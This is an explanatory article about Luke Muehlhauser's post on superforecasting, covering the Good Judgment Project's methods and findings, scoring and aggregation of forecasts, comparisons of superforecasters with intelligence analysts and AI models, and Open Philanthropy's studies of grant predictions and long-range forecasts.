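# Luke Muehlhauser's "Superforecasting in a nutshell" and its use for AI forecasting

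## What the post says

*Superforecasting in a nutshell* is a short blog post by Luke Muehlhauser, dated 22 February 2021, on how organisations can get trustworthy probabilities for events that no statistical model can handle. The method is to track the accuracy of many people's forecasts, find the few people who are most accurate year after year, and combine their forecasts. The term "superforecasters" for these people comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015. Muehlhauser does not mention AI, but researchers have since asked superforecasters many questions about AI progress and risk.

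Muehlhauser wrote the post for people in organisations, from small groups to the CIA, who regularly have to act on a guess about the future. He worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's staff page *Luke Muehlhauser*, he joined in 2015 after running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and forecasting was one of the subjects he studied as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy. He now directs Coefficient Giving's grants on AI governance and international policy.

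### Questions without a dataset

Muehlhauser says reliable forecasts are possible even without a large record of similar past events, "if you do it right". Amazon can predict when a parcel will arrive because it can feed a model data on a huge number of past parcels. Nobody has a comparable record for predicting whether an innovative product will succeed, whether China will invade Taiwan in the next decade, or whether a pandemic will spread worldwide.

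One candidate is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. Muehlhauser calls these markets promising but passes over them because they are "mostly illegal in the US". That remark is now out of date. The National Law Review lists several exchanges with a federal designation to offer such contracts, including Kalshi, which got its designation in 2020. States are still disputing the contracts, and *Court hands U.S. states a win*, from CBS News, reports that an appeals court sided with Nevada in August 2026 in treating Kalshi's sports contracts as gambling.

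Muehlhauser recommends a method with three steps. First, an organisation measures how accurate its forecasts are. Muehlhauser writes that hedge funds do this, but journalism, philanthropy, scientific research and the US intelligence community mostly don't, with a few exceptions such as an internal prediction market for intelligence analysts. Next, the organisation identifies the forecasters who outperform the rest for several years in a row; Muehlhauser suggests the top 0.1%. Finally, it asks those people its questions and uses an aggregate of their answers, such as a median or a weighted average.

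The first step rules out most of what people call forecasting, though it sounds trivial. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, so no outcome can prove the forecaster wrong. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives a case where such vagueness did harm. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put the odds of a successful landing at the Bay of Pigs at roughly 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy allegedly took that to mean better odds.

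The 0.1% in the second step is only an illustration. The Good Judgment Project took the top 2% each year. Its first season started with 2,246 people, so 0.1% would have been about two people.

### The tournament

Muehlhauser bases his case on one very large study. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. Each team recruited its own forecasters and submitted probabilities every day, and IARPA scored all the teams on the same questions. Mellers and colleagues report that one team, the Good Judgment Project, gathered over a million forecasts on more than 500 events from thousands of volunteers. By the end of the second year, the project was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams.

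IARPA's questions had to matter to US policy, have an unambiguous answer and usually resolve within a year. IARPA excluded events that looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely, which it considered too easy. The questions ranged from oil prices to whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

The randomized trials that Muehlhauser mentions were part of the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) describes the project's first two years. The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive either no training or a module of about 45 minutes, and to work alone, alone but with sight of the crowd's forecasts, in a team, or in a prediction market. Training and working in teams both helped. For the second year, the project also put 60 of the best performers from the first year into five elite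 teams of 12.

That last step wasn't randomised, which weakens the evidence somewhat. The experiments can show how much a training module adds, but they can't separate the superforecasters' talent from the effect of giving them a flattering title and clever teammates. Tetlock and colleagues list this among the things they still wanted to test. The difference may not matter much to an organisation that only wants good forecasts, as long as it copies the whole procedure.

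The project's best way of combining forecasts beat the simple average of forecasts from untrained people working alone by 60%, and beat the other teams by 40%. In the second year, the superforecasters' averaged forecasts already surpassed the accuracy targets IARPA had set for the fourth year.

### Scoring a probability

Percentages like these need a measure of error, and IARPA used the Brier score. For a yes/no question it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and saying 50% to everything earns 0.25 whatever happens. (The Good Judgment papers add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every number and gives a scale from 0 to 2. The scores below are on the 0-to-1 scale.)

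The rule rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is q but states p. The score to expect is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q. Exaggerating for effect and hedging for safety both cost points on average.

A forecaster's score on any single question is mostly noise. In September 2011 the project asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, about the rate for other four-month periods, and lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a very poor 0.72 on that question, worse than untrained people working alone. Only a long run of questions could show whether 20% was a bad forecast.

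Over a long run, the Brier score splits into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability.

Calculating calibration error and resolution starts with grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often each group's events happened and how often events happened overall, so it measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. Variability depends only on the questions and equals r(1 − r), where r is the overall rate at which events happened.

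Suppose events happen 20% of the time in a set of questions, so variability is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. One forecaster says 20% every time. Another recognizes that half the questions have a 5% chance and the other half 35%, and forecasts those probabilities. A third tells the two halves apart just as well but gives forecasts that are too extreme, 0% and 40%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
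|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Says 5% or 35%, correctly | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 |
| Says 0% or 40%, where the truth is 5% or 35% | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | 0.14 |

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. The forecaster who always says 20% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which event to prepare for, and the overconfident one scores better despite being miscalibrated.

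### The two findings

Muehlhauser's first finding is that the method produced "very well-calibrated" forecasts, meaning that those at 20% came true 20% of the time, those at 80% came true 80% of the time, and so on. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), the most detailed study of the project's calibration, analyzed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions. It compared the probability that forecasters gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome occurred. On average, they gave it a probability of 65.4%, and it occurred 63.3% of the time. Earlier research on overconfidence, most of it not about forecasting, had found an average gap of about nine percentage points. In this study, the gap was under one point among trained people in teams and a little over four among untrained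 people working alone.

The forecasts were overconfident near certainty. Forecasts at 95% came true 90% of the time, and forecasts at 100%, which made up 7.8% of the total, came true only 84% of the time. Much of this overconfidence came from bold forecasts that people made early in a question's life and never revised. This matters for forecasting rare disasters because, on a yes/no question, 95% for "no" is the same forecast as 5% for "yes". A 90% hit rate would mean that events given a 5% chance happened about 10% of the time.

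Moore and colleagues, however, studied ordinary volunteers and excluded the superforecasters. They also examined individual forecasts, whereas Muehlhauser recommends an aggregate, so their numbers are only indirect evidence about his claim. Using second-year data in their 2014 paper, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters were better calibrated than trained members of regular teams but still slightly overconfident. "Very well-calibrated" is a fair description, but it is an idealisation to say that events given a 20% chance happen exactly 20% of the time. The idealisation is least reliable for probabilities near 0% or 100%.

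The second finding is that the method was far more accurate than a typical forecaster or the other approaches in the tournament. The evidence for this is strong. On second-year questions that stayed open for at least a month, superforecasters averaged about 0.125 in the first week and 0.035 in the last, against 0.23 and 0.13 for untrained people working alone. Superforecasters were therefore about as accurate in the first week as the untrained people were in the last. Mellers and colleagues attribute much of this lead to resolution, meaning that superforecasters were better at telling which events would happen. Superforecasters were also more modest about what they knew. (The post originally included a claim that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than professional intelligence analysts, but Muehlhauser removed it on 7 March 2022.)

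The 344 questions in the calibration study were short-range, staying open for 114 days on average and 549 at most. Yet Muehlhauser explains calibration with the example of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan within ten years. If the method gives it a 10% chance, he writes, the reader can be "pretty confident" that the odds are close to that. He qualifies this considerably in a footnote, saying that nobody knows how well superforecasting, or any other method that relies on human judgement, works at long range. He has "just a hunch" that forecasts on well-specified long-range questions would be well calibrated but not very strong on resolution.

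If the hunch is right, superforecasters looking a decade ahead would resemble the forecaster in the table who always says 20%. An insurer covering many separate risks could use such forecasts, since the expected total would be about right. But a government worried about a particular invasion would learn little more than how often invasions happen.

### The advice

Muehlhauser says that in his experience very few people in US intelligence and national security had even heard of the study's results, although the intelligence community had paid for the study to improve its own estimates. His only other evidence is an exchange in *John O. Brennan on Life in the CIA (Ep. 111)*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in November 2020. The economist Tyler Cowen asks Brennan, director of the CIA until 2017, whether he knows of Tetlock's superforecasters, and Brennan replies, "Not familiar.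 Not quite, no."

This is thin evidence about a very large bureaucracy. Brennan then promises to look into the approach, but adds that he would never tell analysts to rely on one kind of forecasting and that he hates the word "prediction". He describes the analyst's job as laying out the variables and how they might interact. That work may be useful to a president, but it doesn't produce a number to score, which Muehlhauser's first step requires.

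His advice depends on the organisation's size. One the size of the CIA or the Department of Defense has enough staff and makes enough forecasts to run all three steps itself, and may have to do so for secrecy. A smaller one can hire forecasters whose records someone else has already checked. Muehlhauser names Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project; Hypermind, which gives extra weight to "champion forecasters" with long records on questions for corporate clients; and Metaculus, a forecasting platform that was then starting to identify its most accurate users. Open Philanthropy had bought forecasts from all three. He suggests a large organisation might also start with one of them as a cheap trial.

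All three would also take conditional questions, such as how likely outcome X is if the client chooses A and how likely it is if the client chooses B. For an organisation with a decision to make, this is the most attractive offer in the post, but also the hardest to check, because once the client has chosen A, nobody finds out whether the forecast for B was any good. The calibration study had the same problem with its conditional questions, which made up 72 of the 344. One was about the chance of another North Korean nuclear test if a United Nations committee added names to a sanctions list, and the chance if it did not. Only the forecast for what the committee actually did could be scored.

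Muehlhauser does not discuss another risk of comparing the two answers. A forecaster may reason that a company would only choose A if it were already in difficulty, and so predict worse results under A. Even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the company would be wrong to treat the difference between them as the effect of its choice.

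## How superforecasters are found and their forecasts combined

Muehlhauser's second step leaves an organisation to decide how many forecasters to keep and how long to track them first. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes the Good Judgment Project's method, which is to start with thousands of people, ask them at least 100 questions that will resolve within six to nine months, and keep the most accurate 2%.

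### Luck and skill

Somebody would finish in the top 2% even if forecasting were pure luck, so the winners' skill has to be judged by how they do afterwards. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 of the project's volunteers through two seasons and 199 questions. After the first 25 questions had closed, when the volunteers had answered only about 15 each, they picked out the 100 most accurate people and the 100 least accurate. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups' accuracy stayed more than half a standard deviation apart on average. A short record is therefore enough to sort a crowd roughly, although it is weak evidence about any one person.

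Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that individuals' accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. The 70% figure is surprisingly high given the correlation. If scores were normally distributed with that correlation, only about a quarter of the forecasters in the top 2% one year would be in the top 2% the next.

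The elite teams are a likely reason so many stayed. Mellers and colleagues saw no sign that the first superforecasters slipped back towards the average in their second year, and compared the effect of putting top performers together to a "steroid injection". *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". An organisation that picks its best forecasters but leaves them to work alone should probably expect some of their lead to fade.

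Some people object that the word "superforecaster" suggests a separate kind of person, when it only marks a cutoff. Someone who just misses the top 2% forecasts about as well as someone who just makes it. David Manheim, a critic of the concept, reduces the phenomenon to intelligence, open-mindedness and "giving a damn", according to a comment under Arb Research's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). The objection seems right, but it barely affects Muehlhauser's procedure, which only requires people who are reliably better than the rest. It is still a reason to doubt that the title qualifies someone to forecast on any subject, since the project awarded it for accuracy on one season of mostly geopolitical questions.

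Selection was only part of what made the forecasts good. The table gives average Brier scores from the project's second year, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of questions open for at least a month.

| Group | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.195 |
| Alone, trained | 0.18 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.14 |
| Superforecasters | 0.095 |

Together, training and an ordinary team closed slightly more than half of the gap between an untrained person working alone and a superforecaster. The rest came from selecting the best forecasters and having them work with each other. The table may understate the value of training, because some of the "untrained" people had taken a different training module the year before.

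### What accurate forecasters do

How often people updated their forecasts had the strongest link to accuracy of anything Mellers, Stone and colleagues measured. The number of forecasts a person made per question had a correlation of 0.49 with accuracy, compared with 0.30 for time spent on a question before forecasting and 0.23 for a test of pattern recognition. Superforecasters averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of regular teams averaged 1.6.

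People who update their forecasts often are more accurate partly because they have newer information when they revise. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast, frequent updating no longer predicted accuracy, but intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork still did.

The best-supported habit for making a first guess is to start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before, and then adjust for the details of the case. The project asked trained forecasters to tag their written explanations with the principles they had used. Kokotajlo reports that, of these principles, only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. This is only a correlation, and it depends on forecasters describing their own reasoning correctly.

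Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* also recommends breaking a hard question into parts and changing forecasts in many small steps, with an occasional large one when the news warrants it. One of its examples is whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium. A positive test depends on several things, such as whether polonium would still be detectable years later, and a forecaster can estimate each one separately. This helps avoid the temptation to answer only the easier question of whether Israel would have been willing to kill him.

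Kokotajlo found it hard to tell how much of the book's portrait of superforecasters comes from data and how much from Tetlock's interviews. There is some evidence that the small steps carry information: superforecasters' accuracy fell when researchers rounded their probabilities. (Kokotajlo first wrote that rounding to the nearest five percentage points was enough, then added that the right figure may be ten.)

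Actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view, correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.10), despite its fame. The volunteers as a group scored high on the questionnaire, which may have left too little variation to show a stronger correlation. Even so, an organisation choosing forecasters would learn much more from watching them work than from testing them. Personality and ability tests together had a multiple correlation with accuracy of 0.31, compared with 0.54 for forecast updating and deliberation time.

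### Combining the forecasts

Muehlhauser's third step, combining the forecasts, can be as simple as taking a median. The project's best formula gave more weight to people with good records and less to old forecasts, then "extremized" the result by pushing it further from 50%.

The natural scale for this is log-odds, which for a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). It is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Suppose three people forecast 70%, 70% and 80%. Their log-odds are 0.85, 0.85 and 1.39, which average to 1.03, or about 74%. Giving the third person double weight because of a better record raises the combined forecast only to 75%, while doubling the unweighted average log-odds raises it to about 89%.

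The combined forecast can reasonably be more confident than any of the three individual forecasts because each forecaster may have different evidence. Suppose all three started at 50% and each then found one independent clue. Independent evidence adds up in log-odds, so someone who had seen all three clues should be at about 3.1, or 96%. If all three had read the same article instead, combining their forecasts would add no evidence, and 74% would be the right answer. The correct multiplier in this example lies between one, when the forecasters share all their evidence, and three, when they share none.

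The factor of two is only an illustration, and the Good Judgment Project fitted its own factors to data. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues derived a formula with one adjustable parameter, using a dataset of more than 1,300 experts. Having only one parameter makes the formula less likely to fit quirks of past questions.

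A badly chosen factor makes forecasts worse. In the example, moving from 74% to 89% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 81% of the time. The effect is more drastic for rare events. If every forecaster says 5%, doubling the log-odds gives 0.3%, so a formula tuned on ordinary geopolitical questions could make a serious risk look negligible.

Extremizing also improves accuracy less when forecasters have already shared what they know. Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris and Marc Koehler of Good Judgment Inc. report that aggregation formulas have generally not made superforecasters' forecasts significantly more accurate, as one would expect when teammates regularly share news and arguments. A client who buys superforecasts can probably use the median without adjusting it.

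### The comparison with intelligence analysts

Aggregation is also central to a claim that Muehlhauser removed from his post, that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than professional intelligence analysts. The claim traces back to a study by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and colleagues, which compared the Good Judgment Project's best aggregation method with an intelligence community prediction market whose traders were analysts with access to classified information. On 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the project's error was 0.15, about 35% lower than the analysts' 0.23.

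But the two sides had combined their forecasts differently. The project's method, "All Surveys Logit", weighted people's forecasts by their past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, then extremized the combined forecast. The analysts used a prediction market, apparently with little trading. According to Arb Research, a consultancy that reviewed the evidence in March 2022, the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse. So much of the 35% probably came from the formula. Goldstein's team also chose that formula after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

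The comparison also did not isolate superforecasters. Arb's review at first said that superforecasters had beaten the intelligence community, until a reader, Tim Oliver, pointed out that the winning pool contained thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment Inc. later confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool. The mistake was easy to make, since Mellers and co-authors had described the study the same way in 2017. Muehlhauser corrected his post the day after Arb published.

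Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that no direct comparison exists but offer an indirect one. In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters had their own prediction market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of All Surveys Logit, the method that had beaten the analysts a year earlier. This is suggestive at best, because the questions changed between the years and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two were equally accurate. Tetlock's figures offer similar indirect support: he puts superforecaster teams 15% to 30% ahead of the project's prediction markets, and one such market had roughly matched the analysts. The removed claim may well be true, but Arb knew of no study that had tested it.

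Even a clear win over the analysts' market would not show that generalists beat experts, because analysts specialise but could trade on any question, including ones outside their field. One commenter on Arb's review gave the hypothetical example of an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble.

Arb looked for every study that compared skilled forecasters with experts and found surprisingly few, many of them poorly analysed. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. Arb remained confident that good forecasters beat the public and simple statistical models, but not that they beat experts.

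Warren Hatch of Good Judgment Inc. replied that most of the research Arb cited didn't include superforecasters at all, and that the best results come from using them together with experts. The first point is fair, but it also means we lack evidence that superforecasters are better than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's later *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports overall parity between superforecasters and domain experts, on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. For an organisation without experts on call, parity is still a good reason to hire superforecasters.

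### AI systems as forecasters

AI models can now make forecasts more cheaply than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a regular test in which AI models estimate the probabilities of future events. Each round has 500 yes/no questions. The institute generates half of them (for example, whether a country will see more riots than usual) from data series and takes the other half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The models can't have memorised the answers because nobody knows them yet.

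In October 2025, superforecasters were still more accurate than the best language models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would match superforecasters in November 2026.

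It came sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on the market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events.

Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasts, disputes what this means. The human score comes from a single round in July 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare it with newer models. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters in that round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. If so, the benchmark left out teamwork and revision, which the project's research ties most closely to accuracy. The institute acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable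 over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Another complication is that ForecastBench gives competing systems the current market price for each market question, which they can copy. GPT-4.5 mostly did so, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none that demonstrably beat the price it had seen. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A tie on these questions may therefore mainly show that both sides stay near the market price.

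A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post made the opposite complaint, that the test was unfair to the models because it compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median usually beats most of its members, so the complaint matters when asking whether a model forecasts better than a person. For Muehlhauser's purposes the median is the right comparison, because he tells organisations to buy aggregate forecasts. The complaint is also weaker now because Cassi's system combines several models.

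*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. The professionals had more of an edge as individuals, with four of the ten scoring higher than every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so choosing the best forecasters before averaging helps with bots too.

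In November 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A small organisation following Muehlhauser's advice today would have good reason to try an AI forecaster first, at least for short-range questions with clear answers. Alexander's list of what researchers still need to test begins with conditional questions.

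## Open Philanthropy's forecasting work and the problem of long-range forecasts

Open Philanthropy followed at least the first of Muehlhauser's three steps in its own grantmaking. Its staff put probabilities on what their grants would achieve and later checked the results.

### Predictions about grants

Staff members who recommend a grant fill in an internal template with an optional section for predictions. Each prediction has a probability, an outcome and a date, as Prieto explains in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022). For example, one investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by the start of 2018. Each prediction goes into a database, and the person who made it usually marks it true or false later, often when the grant comes up for renewal.

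Muehlhauser set out the reasons for this practice in an internal document. The practice spares colleagues vague phrases such as "seems likely" and gives staff some feedback on their judgement, which is useful because the effects of a grant are often hard to measure.

By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and investigators had marked 743 as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217. About half of the predictions came true, so variability was about 0.25. Prieto puts resolution at 0.037, which leaves a calibration error of about 0.004. Staff had a good sense of how much they knew, but their predictions accounted for only about 15% of the variability.

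Prieto's main warning is that staff were overconfident when they gave predictions more than a 90% chance. This is based on only eight predictions, five of which came true. Staff gave 44 predictions a chance of 10% or less, averaging 6%, and five of those (about 11%) came true. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were similarly overconfident when they were nearly certain.

Muehlhauser explains the low resolution by saying that anyone can become better calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but telling likely events from unlikely ones takes research. Most of these forecasts took seconds or minutes. For comparison, Prieto cites a score of 0.21 for untrained volunteers in the Good Judgment Project's first year, though they answered different questions and could revise their forecasts. The grant predictions come from whoever handles the grant rather than from the staff with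 the best records, so they don't test Muehlhauser's full procedure.

The scores may overstate the staff's accuracy, because investigators choose their own questions and score their own predictions. They can pick easy questions or resolve unclear cases in their own favor. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, and investigators had left 115 unassessed, some because the wording was too vague. Prieto also formed all his hypotheses after looking at the data.

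The same problem affects Prieto's most surprising result, that predictions about the distant future were about as accurate as those about the near future. About half of the predictions were for events no more than two years away, and 13% were for events four or more years away. Prieto suspects that investigators only make long-range predictions about things that seem predictable. On PredictionBook, a site where users choose what to forecast, longer-range forecasts scored better than shorter-range ones. In the Good Judgment Project, where outsiders set the questions, forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they were.

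### Learning from old forecasts

Muehlhauser had been studying how far ahead people can forecast since at least 2016. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, from that year, examines 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. A panel of eight experts had judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The forecast that businesses would use computers was correct, for example, but the one about human hibernation was not. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the list, which Muehlhauser reads as huge overconfidence.

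Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) examines the argument that people should discount AI predictions because the field has promised too much before. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought computers with adult human-level intelligence were more than 50 years away.

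Neither study could settle how much to trust forecasts of ten years or more in general. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for large collections of old forecasts but could learn little from them.

Many of the long-range forecasts were too vague to mark right or wrong. One from 1964 was that "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988", with no definition of "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check, because the figures were unavailable or the sources disagreed. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody could check their calibration.

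Even a good score may only mean that the questions were easy. Judging difficulty requires a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend or a poll of educated people at the time, and Muehlhauser seldom found one. Many exercises had no plan for checking the answers, so the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. When one method beats another, the lack of randomised trials makes it hard to say why. The lessons might also not apply to grantmaking, where staff write their questions quickly and rarely have a clear base rate.

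Open Philanthropy also commissioned a new study of old long-range forecasts, with disappointing results. According to the notes Open Philanthropy published with Muehlhauser's report, the researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described which antennas Earth's deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The researchers marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Muehlhauser advised against drawing any major conclusions from the study.

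A better approach would be to run careful experiments with long-range questions, but the results would take at least ten years. The closest available example was Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project, which began in the 1980s. Tetlock asked specialists and non-specialists to forecast political and economic events up to 25 years ahead. When he published his findings in 2005, only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year forecasts had come due.

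Experts' accuracy in that project declined less over longer ranges than Muehlhauser had assumed, although people sometimes cite the project as evidence that accuracy declines towards chance after five years. Accuracy was already low at short range. By Tetlock's own conversion, experts' forecasts captured roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes at one to two years, and 13% at what he called long range, usually three to five years.

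### The 375-day chart

Muehlhauser found a more hopeful sign in an unpublished report by the Good Judgment Project. With permission, he reproduced a chart of accuracy against the number of days left before a question closed. The measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Calibration doesn't affect AUC, so a forecaster who halved every probability would get the same score.

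About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than guessing, while superforecasters did substantially better and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser wrote that this is at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over much longer periods. If it does decline that slowly, his later hunch that their long-range forecasts would have weak resolution may be too pessimistic, since accuracy here is measured by AUC, which measures much the same skill as resolution.

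Critics replied that the shape of the chart depends on which questions the project asked. Questions about whether the Sun will still exist would produce a high, flat line, and questions about coin flips would produce a low, flat one. Most of the project's forecasts were made one to six months ahead, so the results at 375 days must come from the minority of questions that stayed open for more than a year, which may have differed from the rest.

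Questions with a deadline add another distortion. Suppose a region has a 50% chance of a large earthquake within a year, with the risk constant throughout. If nine tenths of the year pass without one, the chance of one in the remaining weeks is about 7%. Forecasters can then be much more confident, even though they are no better at predicting earthquakes. Some of the improvement in forecasts near the closing date probably occurs because less time remains for the event to happen.

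The critics are right that nobody can extend the chart's line to ten years. But easy questions are a poor explanation for the gap between superforecasters and ordinary forecasters at 375 days, because the ordinary forecasters were close to guessing. The chart is decent evidence that superforecasters can forecast about a year ahead on the kind of question the project asked.

### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

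The last of the 25-year forecasts in Tetlock's older dataset came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analysed them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), with funding from Open Philanthropy and others. They thank Muehlhauser for his "prodding", without which the article might never have existed.

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes. The groups were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the first group and 11 of the second counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation because they had worked on it professionally. The rest were well-educated generalists.

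Specialists did better on proliferation, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for generalists. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and generalists 0.092, a difference that was not statistically significant. The table gives some of the average 25-year forecasts from a follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues.

| Country | Became a declared nuclear power | Specialists | Generalists |
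|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |

The specialists' forecasts of nuclear proliferation were hardly less accurate at longer ranges. Their AUC slipped from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that the two topics differ because building a bomb depends on a fairly short list of conditions that specialists know well, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. Tetlock and colleagues found this explanation convincing.

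However, the proliferation result rests on only three countries changing status, and Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year, 1998. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance, and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Still, the specialists spent about a minute on each country, and rather than simply predicting no change, they picked out all three that went nuclear, though they also thought Iran slightly more likely than not to do so.

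Forecasting over 25 years also requires arithmetic that people find hard. An event with a 10% chance in each five-year period has a 41% chance over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than this formula implies. That is reasonable for someone who expects the danger to decrease, but it may also mean they stayed too close to their first number.

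The 1997 group also forecast the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. Proliferation specialists gave 11% over 25 years and generalists 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if someone had, so this single outcome can't show which group had the better estimate.

Tetlock and colleagues conclude that the Brier score is a poor incentive for forecasting catastrophes. If a disaster happens, a person who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and a person who gave it 10% scores 0.81, which is a small reward for assigning ten times the probability. They recommend a logarithmic score instead, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The first person would then score 4.6 and the second 2.3.

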